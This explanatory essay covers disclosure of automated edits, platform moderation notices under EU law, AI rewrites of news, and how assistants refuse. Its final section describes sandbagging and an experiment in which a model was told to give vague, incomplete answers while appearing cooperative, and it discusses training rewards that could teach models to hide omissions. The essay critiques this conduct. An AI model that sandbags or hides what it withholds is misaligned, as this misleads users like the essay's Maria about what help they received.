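If warnings do little, a fuller explanation of the system might do more. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. Each person then had about 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which offered up to five ways to continue a sentence. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

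Participants who saw the longer explanation accepted more of the faulty suggestions, relative to the length of their letters, and finished with more errors. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. Human reviewers found no difference between the groups in relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues had expected the longer explanation to make people more careful, and they suggest that it may have made them trust the system too much.

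The result needs to be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that watched the short video but only 42% of the group that watched the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained the accepted mistakes, but the final error counts also included mistakes that participants had typed themselves. In the pilot, with eight people, the result was the opposite, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one.

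Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that general education about AI can replace information about particular changes. Participants in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so they already knew the assistant could make mistakes. Underlining the faulty word would have shown them where to look.

### Tracked changes, summaries and clean text

Word processors have long offered tracked changes, which show each insertion and deletion and let the writer accept or reject it. An AI tool can instead return clean text, with or without a summary of what it changed. The best choice depends on how many changes there are and how much harm the worst one could do.

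In a made-up example, a consultant asks a model to polish a 1,500-word report, and it makes 120 changes. All but two are harmless. One shortens "at least 30 days" to "30 days", and the other changes a cost of 65 to 85.

| What the tool returns | What the consultant sees | What the consultant may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | The finished report | Both harmful changes |
| A summary written by the model | A few sentences about the edits | Changes the model made by mistake |
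| All tracked changes | 120 marks | The two harmful ones among the 118 |
| Selected tracked changes | Five marks, on numbers, names and words such as "not" or "at least" | A change of meaning made in ordinary words |

At three seconds each, the full set of marks takes six minutes to review, and most of them concern commas and word order. The research on warnings suggests that the consultant's attention will fade well before the end. The five selected marks take 15 seconds. An ordinary comparison program can find them by checking the new text against the old, so the model doesn't have to report its own mistakes. The consultant should still be able to open the full set, because some harmful changes won't involve a number or a name.

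A summary is more useful for edits that tracked changes display poorly. If the model moves a paragraph from page three to page one, tracked changes may show a long deletion and insertion, while a summary can describe the move in a sentence. But the summary doesn't prove that the paragraph's contents are unchanged, so it works best alongside a comparison of the two versions.

It is reasonable for software to correct text without marking the changes when little is at stake and the original is easy to recover. Few people would want tracked changes in a message to a friend. Tracked changes can also show the recipient all the deleted wording if the writer forgets to remove them.

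Tracking also fails when the model rewrites everything, because the old paragraph appears crossed out above the new one and the consultant has to compare them line by line. A tool can avoid this by limiting what the model may change. If the consultant asked only for spelling corrections, the program could accept replacements of single words and copy everything else from the original. The program would need to enforce that limit, because a model may not keep to small edits on its own. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for making precise edits, and all four did slightly worse than without them, partly because they often wrote out whole files anyway.

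### Article 50 and standard editing

European law also distinguishes small corrections from rewriting. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate, and to make that content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule exempts systems that assist with standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

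The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count small improvements to grammar, readability and format as standard editing. A change that materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the content is no longer standard editing.

| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | Summaries |
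| Minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translation and transcription | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes an image's meaning |
| Noise reduction and minor colour correction | Imitating a particular person's voice |

A tool that makes both minor and substantial changes is exempt only for the minor ones. An email program could therefore correct "recieve" without marking the correction, but it would have to mark a paragraph it had substantially rewritten. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

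Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems allowed a much shorter delay for marking output. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

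The rule is meant to help people tell whether AI produced or manipulated what they read, hear or watch, so it does little for the writer in any of the cases above. A watermark on the consultant's report would let a client's software detect that AI had been involved, but it would not show the consultant that 65 had become 85.

The exemption also depends on the kind of edit, which roughly indicates how much harm an error could do. Translation replaces every word of a text, and many people who use it can't read one of the two languages. If a translated leaflet gives the wrong dose in fluent prose, its readers are no more likely to notice the error than the people who received Xerox's scans were.

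## What should platforms say when they remove, demote or rewrite content?

Filtering affects at least two people, the author and the intended reader. The author knows what the message or post contained but often can't tell whether anyone received it, and the reader can't tell what is missing. Together they could often spot a mistake, but neither has a reason to ask the other.

Suppose Priya emails a job application to a small firm, where Tom handles recruitment, and the firm's filter mistakes it for spam. What Priya and Tom can find out depends on what the filter does next. The table also covers two things social platforms do with posts.

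| What the system does | What the author can tell | What the reader can tell | Who can start to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves an email to a spam folder | Nothing | That it arrived, if they open the folder | The reader |
| Drops an email silently | Nothing | Nothing | Only the operator |
| Removes a post and sends a notice | That the post is gone, and perhaps why | Sometimes that something is missing | The author |
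| Demotes a post that still looks normal to its author | Nothing certain | Nothing | Only the operator |

A spam folder is a kind of log, and few people read it. If two of the 1,000 messages in Tom's folder are genuine, he would need about 17 minutes to look for them at one second per subject line. But if Priya phones to ask about her application, Tom can search for her name and find it in seconds. If the filter had deleted her email without keeping a record, he could only ask her to send it again, and the filter might delete that one too.

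A mail server can also refuse a message during delivery, and Priya's own server then sends her a failure notice. That helps an honest sender, but it also lets a spammer learn which messages get through. If the firm's server accepts the message first and sends a failure notice later, the notice may go to a stranger whose address the spammer forged. The spam folder is therefore a sensible compromise for bulk spam, because recipients can still find a message they want without the spammer learning that it was filtered.

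Demotion means showing a post to fewer people, for example by ranking it lower or leaving it out of search results. Users often call secret demotion a shadow ban. If Priya's posts usually get between 100 and 900 views and one gets 120, she can't tell whether the platform demoted it or people found it dull.

Platforms defend secrecy partly by arguing that abusive users who receive a notice will open new accounts. Suppose a platform hides 1,000 comments a day and is right about 950 of them. If a tenth of the abusers respond to a notice by opening a new account, notices lead to 95 new abusive accounts a day and give 50 innocent authors a chance to appeal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the platform catches repeat offenders. But the platform can count the new accounts, whereas the 50 authors won't complain if they don't know what happened, so it will tend to underestimate the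 harm done by silence.

Readers don't always benefit from being told that content was hidden. If a filter hides 20 abusive comments under someone's photo, 20 placeholders would show that person how much abuse there was. Keeping the comments in a folder they can open when they choose seems kinder.

### Readers who don't know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 (62.5%) did not know the News Feed hid some of their friends' posts. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

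Seven participants assumed that friends whose posts never appeared did not post at all, and one thought a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account. Others believed that friends had chosen not to share posts with them. The filter therefore also affected the people who wrote the posts, because friends who might have replied or offered support never saw them.

The researchers built a tool called FeedVis that showed each participant everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had displayed. Many were surprised, and 19 were dissatisfied or angry, including some who already knew about the filter but not whose posts it hid. When participants could re-sort their friends into categories based on how often each friend's posts should appear, they moved an average of 43% of their friends. But they wanted only about 17% of the posts they reviewed to be treated differently,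 and 21 participants came to appreciate the filter during the session. Many hidden posts were things like birthday wishes between other people.

Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had started to influence what they saw, for example by changing the sorting or liking posts more selectively. One had left Facebook, saying, "I felt like I was being lied to."

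The study had no comparison group, and the ten people who didn't reply may have felt differently. The 62.5% figure is also out of date, since far more people have probably heard of feed algorithms by now. The findings about how people learned of the filter may still hold. Participants who had used Facebook for longer or had more friends were no more likely to know about it. All seven who managed a page or group did know, and they mentioned Facebook's figures for how many people each post had reached. The sample is small, but it suggests that authors can infer a filter from a simple count, even if they can't tell why it acted. A companion paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, identified ten "folk theories", some unexpected, that users held about how the feed worked.

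A platform can't sensibly notify readers of each post it hides, because the notices would amount to the unfiltered feed. It can instead let readers switch to that feed, much as they would check a spam folder. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed. The court ordered Meta to keep that setting when people reopened the app or moved to another part of it (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). An appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Dutch Appeals Court Upholds Ruling Requiring Chronological Feeds on Facebook and Instagram*).

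### Do explanations improve what people post?

Authors are easier to inform, because each removal concerns a particular person and post. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators remove about a fifth of all posts and often explain a removal in a public comment. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after they had lost a post (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

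Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, applied regression models to a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining a removal was associated with lower odds that the user's later posts would be removed. Explanations from human moderators were not associated with significantly lower odds than explanations from bots.

Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the difference may partly reflect who received them. Moderators might explain the rules to newcomers who make honest mistakes and not bother with persistent trolls. The newcomers would later behave better than the trolls even if none of them read the explanation. A regression can adjust for recorded facts such as earlier removals, but not for a moderator's impression that someone is willing to learn.

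People may also behave better after breaking a rule whether or not a moderator acts. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) accounted for this by using the delay before a removal, when some authors were still posting and did not yet know they would lose a comment. Removal reduced immediate rule-breaking, but the paper found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

Newer research is somewhat more positive. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes an analysis of about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines. The gain in upvotes seems to conflict with the 2019 result, though popularity is only one measure of quality.

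Explanations may also affect people who merely see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) used data on 85.5 million posts in two large communities to compare users who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders went on to post more, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. The study had no record of who had read the explanation, so it counted everyone who had commented in the thread. People drawn to lively threads might also have posted more anyway, although matching users on their earlier activity should reduce this problem.

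The largest study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 and compared explanations by who delivered them. People went silent least often after a message from a bot and most often after one from an account named for the whole moderation team. Compliance was also highest after bot messages, but the study counted people as compliant if they didn't post much less afterward and didn't have an unusually high share of their later posts moderated. Someone who learned to evade the moderators would therefore count as compliant. The differences may also arise partly because bots deal with more routine violations. Since the study included only people who had received an explanation, it can't show whether giving one works better than giving none.

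The wording may matter too, but no single template is likely to suit every case. Zhou and colleagues found that elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

Explanations take time to write, and most of Reddit's moderators are unpaid. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteers to take on the extra work. If a bot's explanation is about as effective as a person's, bots could do much of that work. The evidence that explanations improve behaviour is modest, but they are worth giving even if they don't, because users can't challenge a mistaken removal they don't know about.

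Researchers can't easily study demotion in the same way, because it leaves no public comment to collect. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen points out that some forms of demotion are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can check whether a platform has removed an account from its search results by searching for it, but outsiders can't readily check whether a recommendation system is showing a post to fewer people than it otherwise would.

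### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

European law requires platforms to tell authors about many of these decisions. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that restricts content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The requirement covers removal, demotion, and the suspension of payments or accounts.

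A statement must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, and whether the service used automated means
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement is due by the date the restriction begins, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The duty applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details. It also excludes "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam, where a notice could help the sender get past the filter next time.

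The spam exception can keep users from learning that their posts were wrongly treated as spam. If a small shop posts ten similar advertisements and a filter wrongly classifies them as spam, the shop is entitled to a statement because its advertisements are not deceptive. But the platform believes the exception applies and sends nothing, so the shop doesn't know it has a decision to dispute. Leerssen notes that courts might read the exception broadly to spare platforms work, which would make such cases more common.

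Article 17 also leaves out readers, since only the author receives the statement. It doesn't cover ordinary ranking by predicted interest either, because the platform isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule when it ranks posts this way. This kind of ranking hid most of the posts in the Eslami study.

### Danny Mekić and X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a doctoral candidate in Leiden, criticised an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. He posted about it on X, where he had more than 20,000 followers. "Shortly afterwards I heard from other twitterers that they couldn't find me," he told Leiden University (2025). X's automated system had associated a post about the plan with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it, and kept his posts out of search results and the timelines of people who did not follow him.

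X did not tell him. He wrote to the company, and X later argued in court that three messages had met its duties under Article 17:

| Date | What X sent | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | An automated reply that mentioned the Help Center | Any sign that X had restricted the account |
| 14 November 2023 | A general description of X's system for detecting child exploitation | Whether the system had acted on his account |
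| 12 January 2024 | A lawyer's letter that identified the post and said X had lifted the restriction | The extent of the restriction and how to challenge it |

The November message described X's general policy, and X couldn't prove that Mekić had received it. Only the January letter told him about the specific restriction, three months after X imposed it. Mekić also told the court that one of X's automated forms had reported no restriction on his account. If so, the form was worse than no reply, because it gave him a reason to stop looking.

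On 5 July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had breached its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber. It awarded him the $1.87 he had asked for, about six days of his monthly fee. It also ordered X to give him an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. X had argued that its terms allowed it to withdraw features at any time, but the court held that such terms were unfair to consumers.

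The court found that X had breached Article 17 but made no order under it. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, not on whole accounts, but the court replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also said that it could not be expected to send such messages at its scale, and the court saw no reason why size should excuse a platform from the law. However, the court refused to formally declare the breach or order a new statement, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had not claimed any harm from the missing notice. A platform can therefore breach Article 17, explain itself only after a user sues, and face no order under the article.

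Leerssen describes a case with a larger award, in which a Belgian court ordered Meta to pay the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 for wrongful and undisclosed visibility restrictions. The court relied on data protection law instead of the DSA.

In a separate case, Mekić also used data protection law to seek access to the data X held about him. A court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose his "reputation scores", his labels and the records in Guano, X's internal log of moderation actions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. It released the log with large parts blacked out, arguing that these were trade secrets and that some could help people get around its systems.

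In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full log and considered each of X's objections separately. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X lost on most of them. X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help anyone evade moderation. The court did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because operators of malicious bots could use them to learn how quickly X's systems respond, and the date was enough for Mekić. Most of what an author needs is of little use to a spammer, so considering each objection separately seems better than accepting or rejecting as a whole the argument that disclosure helps people probe moderation systems.

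### How well do statements of reasons work?

In August 2024, Leerssen saw a "serious lack of compliance" with Article 17 across the major platforms. He based this on academic and journalistic accounts of people who could not find out whether a platform had restricted them. Those accounts show that the problem is real, but they don't measure what share of restrictions come with a proper statement.

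Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database that the European Commission runs. Researchers can use it to study the decisions that platforms report, but a restriction like Mekić's would not appear there if X never wrote a statement. To measure compliance, auditors would have to compare the statements with a platform's internal records. Regulators, auditors and approved researchers can seek access to such records under the DSA, but ordinary users can't.

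A statement is also of limited use if the appeal process doesn't work. In October 2025 the Commission said in preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Mekić got an answer, but he is a legal expert who represented himself in two cases, and he knew what to complain about only because other users had told him.

### Rewriting someone else's work

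Unlike removing a post, rewriting it puts the platform's words under the author's name, so readers may blame the author for the platform's mistakes.

**YouTube Shorts.** In the summer of 2025, some creators noticed that skin looked smoother and edges looked sharper in their Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, than in the files they had uploaded. The musician Rhett Shull, who has a large YouTube channel, said that the result looked AI-generated and could make his audience lose trust in him. In August, YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts. He said it used traditional machine learning, not generative AI, to reduce blur and noise, and compared it to what a modern smartphone does when recording video.

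The comparison overlooks that people who film with a phone see the processed video before they decide to publish it, whereas YouTube changed the video after the creator had approved it. Creators believed that viewers were seeing their files, and viewers could reasonably think that creators had chosen the new look. YouTube later said it was working on an opt-out. Ritchie's statement disclosed the experiment but not which videos it had changed. Article 50 of the AI Act might not have required a mark either, since the Commission's guidelines count noise reduction as standard editing.

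Apple began using AI on iPhones to condense several notifications from an app into one. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. In January 2025, another summary said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, though he had not yet played the final.

Errors in Apple's summaries misled readers and put the BBC's reputation at risk. Apple marked its summaries with a small symbol, and readers could tap to see the original alerts. But the BBC's name and logo were much more prominent, and people often glance at a notification without opening it. The software wrote the summaries on each person's phone, so the BBC could not check them and depended on readers to report mistakes.

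After the BBC complained, Apple said on 6 January that the feature was still in beta and that an update would make it clearer when text was an AI summary. With clearer labels, readers would have known that AI wrote a summary but not whether it was true. Ten days later Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later in 2025 it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change the meaning of the original headline.

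In December 2025 the technology site The Verge reported that Google Discover, a feed of articles in Google's phone app, was showing some users AI-written headlines in place of the publishers' own. An Ars Technica article had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Google's headline for it was "Steam Machine price revealed", although Valve had not announced a price. Google disclosed that AI had generated text and could make mistakes, but only to readers who tapped "See more".

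The headline misled readers about the article, and anyone who opened it could reasonably accuse Ars Technica of writing clickbait. Google first described the change as a small design experiment for some Discover users. In January 2026 it told The Verge that the AI headlines were now a feature and performed well for user satisfaction. That measure would miss much of the harm, because a reader who believes a false headline and scrolls on may be satisfied, and the measure doesn't include publishers.

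Google could instead show the publisher's headline and put its own summary below it, labeled as Google's. This would take up more of a small screen, but readers could compare the two and would know whom to blame if the summary was wrong.

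## Should an assistant always say that it is refusing?

Ars Technica could compare Google's headline with its own. People who ask an assistant a question usually have nothing to compare the answer with, so they depend on the assistant to tell them if it is withholding something.

### Five ways of not fully answering

Suppose Maria's father takes paracetamol for arthritis. He has caught a cold and started taking a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Maria asks an assistant how much he can safely take in a day, and how much would mean he should go to hospital. A pharmacist would answer both questions. But someone planning to harm themselves might also ask about hospital, so suppose the assistant has a rule against giving overdose amounts. It can respond in five ways:

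| Response | What Maria reads | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal with a reason | It can't help, because questions about overdoses may involve self-harm | Explain her situation, drop the part about overdoses, or phone a pharmacist |
| Open refusal without a reason | It can't help with this | Phone a pharmacist, or guess which words caused the problem |
| Partial help that names what is missing | The daily limit, and a statement that it won't give overdose amounts | Use the limit now and phone about the missing amount |
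| Partial help that doesn't | The daily limit and a reminder to read both labels | Use the limit, and perhaps notice that half her question has no answer |
| Sandbagging | It depends on the person, so follow the labels | Very little, because this looks like the best answer available |

Sandbagging means giving a deliberately weaker answer while appearing to try. It overlaps with partial help that doesn't mention what it leaves out, but the two differ in the part the assistant does answer. The unmarked partial answer gives the correct daily limit as clearly as the assistant can. The sandbagged answer is vague even about the limit, so Maria will probably conclude that nothing more definite is known.

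She has some protection because she asked two questions and can see that the assistant answered only one. If she had asked only whether her father could take both medicines, she would have no such sign that something was missing. The omission could matter, since people who have taken too much paracetamol often feel well at first. A one-line refusal would irritate her and give her no medical information, but it would prompt her to phone for advice.

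A provider can get a similar result by quietly sending her question to a weaker model, though the provider makes that decision, not the assistant.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company says it would like Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude should not deliberately give a worse answer "while implying that this is the best it can do". It may keep its reasons to itself if it judges that prudent, but it should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it a good rule for people too.

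Claude could therefore refuse Maria openly in either way, or help with part of her request and say what it left out. The passage clearly excludes sandbagging. It also seems to exclude giving partial help without saying so, because Claude is supposed to make any shortfall clear. Anthropic leaves open how specific Claude has to be. "I can't help with all of this" would arguably comply, although Maria would still have to work out what was missing. Claude also decides when it is prudent to withhold its reasons.

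OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". This plausibly covers withholding an answer, since that is something the model does. But every sentence in Maria's unmarked partial answer is true, so a general commitment to truthfulness doesn't settle whether the assistant has to mention the gap. Anthropic's passage, by contrast, deals with gaps directly.

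Human agency, another of OpenAI's values, is a better reason for telling users that something is missing. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and Maria can't choose to phone a pharmacist about a number she doesn't know is missing. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the wording of a refusal probably depends more on the model's judgement.

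The reorganisation may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Partial help that isn't labelled as partial is one such difficult case, because it can be accurate and safe but still misleading.

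*Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that OpenAI had intended an earlier version of the Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse. This policy disclosure is useful, but Maria would think to consult it only if she knew that the assistant had refused something.

### Training a model to give safe answers

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this went wrong by asking o3, one of these models, how to ignite a firework material from a distance. The model gave full specifications when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light".

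Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then practises on more requests, and other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

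reward = h × s

In an example with invented scores, a full answer to Maria might be very helpful but break the rule on overdose amounts, so h = 1, s = 0.2 and the reward is 0.2. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so h = 0.1, s = 1 and the reward is 0.1. An answer that gives the daily limit and a poisons helpline number might have h = 0.8 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.8. Rewards like these train the model to help as far as the rules allow.

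Openness affects the reward in this formula only through h. Yuan and colleagues count "transparent, well-reasoned refusals" as a form of help, so an answer that says what it left out should score somewhat higher. But there is no separate penalty for hiding the omission. If the scoring model also gives 0.8 to an answer that doesn't mention it, the assistant gains no reward by telling Maria.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, except that it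 was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful than the other version's, by over a point on a four-point scale.

Outside reviewers compared the two small models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time. Mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

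None of these measures records whether an answer told the user what it left out. On the four-point scale, a partial answer gets a 3 whether or not it mentions the gap. The published example is reassuring, though it can't show how often GPT-5 disclosed what it withheld. GPT-5 opened its answer to the firework question by listing the details it would not give, then suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data.

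*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on refusals that offer explanations and safer alternatives. Its method keeps the refusal and tries to make the rest of the answer more constructive, which suits Maria better than an answer that drops the refusal.

### The refusals people prefer

In user studies, people consistently dislike flat refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about things a model can't do and the other about things its policies forbid. The styles were a brief denial without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

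*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked chatbots eight preset questions, such as how vaccines work. They were asked to imagine a harmless motive for half the questions, such as studying medicine, and a harmful one for the other half, such as writing a speech against vaccination. Four of the eight answers were complete, and the other four each used a different kind of refusal, so each kind received 480 ratings. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression results.

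| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Users prefer partial compliance to other ways of not answering. Compared with a full answer, it raised their frustration by 1.11 points, while a flat refusal raised it by 2.85. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design philosophy for assistants.

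However, they had instructed the model that wrote these answers to be vague or incomplete while appearing cooperative, and never to mention a limitation. They call the result an "illusion of compliance". This is the unmarked partial help from Maria's case, and some of it may well be sandbagging. The transparency ratings are particularly worrying, because participants rated answers with hidden omissions about as transparent as refusals that came with an explanation. They were rating how transparent an answer *seemed*, and they couldn't mark it down for an omission they hadn't noticed.

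The experiment also can't show that people prefer not to be told about a refusal. Partial compliance gave participants more information than a refusal did, and it also didn't tell them that anything had been refused. No group received the same partial answer with a sentence saying what was left out. The refusal with a related suggestion comes closest, but it offered different information, so its lower scores may have nothing to do with its honesty. Comparing partial answers with and without that sentence would be inexpensive, and it is the experiment designers most need.

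Such a sentence would probably make users somewhat less satisfied. Ratings in the study depended mostly on how well the answer matched what participants expected, and hardly at all on the motive they had imagined. Pointing out a gap draws attention to how the answer falls short of expectations. But participants rated each answer immediately and had no real use for the information. Maria would care more about the missing amount than someone playing a part would, and her opinion of the assistant would fall much further if she learned in hospital that it had withheld the amount.

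A company that trains a model on users' immediate ratings may therefore teach it to hide omissions, without anyone deciding that it should. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score answers, including some that developers use in training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last. Nine assistants rarely used it on their own. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want. The gap seems at least partly fortunate, because an assistant could give people most of what they liked about these answers, presumably the information, and still say that something is missing.

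### Reasons that lecture, leak or alarm

Even an honest reason can do harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. In 77% of cases, the model declined to do what the prompt asked. These are the reasons it gave:

| Reason for declining | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
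| None | 23% |
| The model's rules don't allow it | 6% |
| The model isn't able to | 1% |

Ninety percent of the refusals were explicit, so current models usually say so when they refuse outright. But Li and colleagues did not analyse the wording of partial answers, which made up 4% of responses, so their study does not show how often models leave something out without saying so.

Many refusals also passed judgement on the user. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance in Britain calls for a non-judgemental attitude. Models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in early 2026 did so in at most 4%. But an apology doesn't necessarily help. Zappavigna (2025) found in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* that chatbots' refusals tend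 to make the request seem a more serious moral matter, even though they open with an apology.

Most of the prompts in Li's study deserved a refusal, and some deserved disapproval. Maria's question deserves neither, and an assistant that mistakes her for someone at risk may tell her that overdosing is dangerous and suggest a crisis line, which she could reasonably find insulting. Someone who is at risk might feel ashamed and stop talking. *Beyond the Single Turn*, a 2026 paper on people who seek mental health support from language models, treats a refusal as part of an experience that develops over a conversation. If so, the assistant's next few messages may matter as much as its reason for refusing. Li and colleagues studied only the models' text, so they can't say how often users react in these ways.

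Giving reasons can also help people get around a rule. If the assistant tells a malicious user that it refused because the question asked for quantities, the user can try again without mentioning them. This is a good argument for keeping some reasons short, but a weaker one for hiding the refusal. A quiet omission tends to deceive honest beginners more than determined attackers, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon will notice when they are missing, while Maria doesn't know what a complete answer looks like. The exception is an answer with plausible mistakes, which might waste an attacker's time but could poison Maria's father.

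### Saying what is missing without saying why

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by saying what it has left out but not why. After giving Maria the daily limit, it could add, "I can't give overdose amounts here, but a pharmacist or poisons helpline can tell you straight away." She can read this in a few seconds, without any implication that she has done something wrong, and she learns no more about the rule than she would by asking again. She also knows exactly what to ask when she calls.

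Maria does lose something when she gets no reason. In Zheng's experiment, explaining a refusal raised its transparency rating from 2.72 to 4.25 and its satisfaction rating from 2.07 to 2.84. A reason also lets people correct a mistake. If Maria knew that the refusal was about self-harm, she could explain about the cold remedy, though an assistant that accepted every such explanation would not be enforcing its rule. It therefore makes sense to give a short reason by default and leave it out when it would do harm, which is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude. Where a reason is appropriate, "my rules don't allow it" is usually kinder than judging the request, and more accurate when the request is harmless. Models in Li's study rarely phrased their refusals that way.

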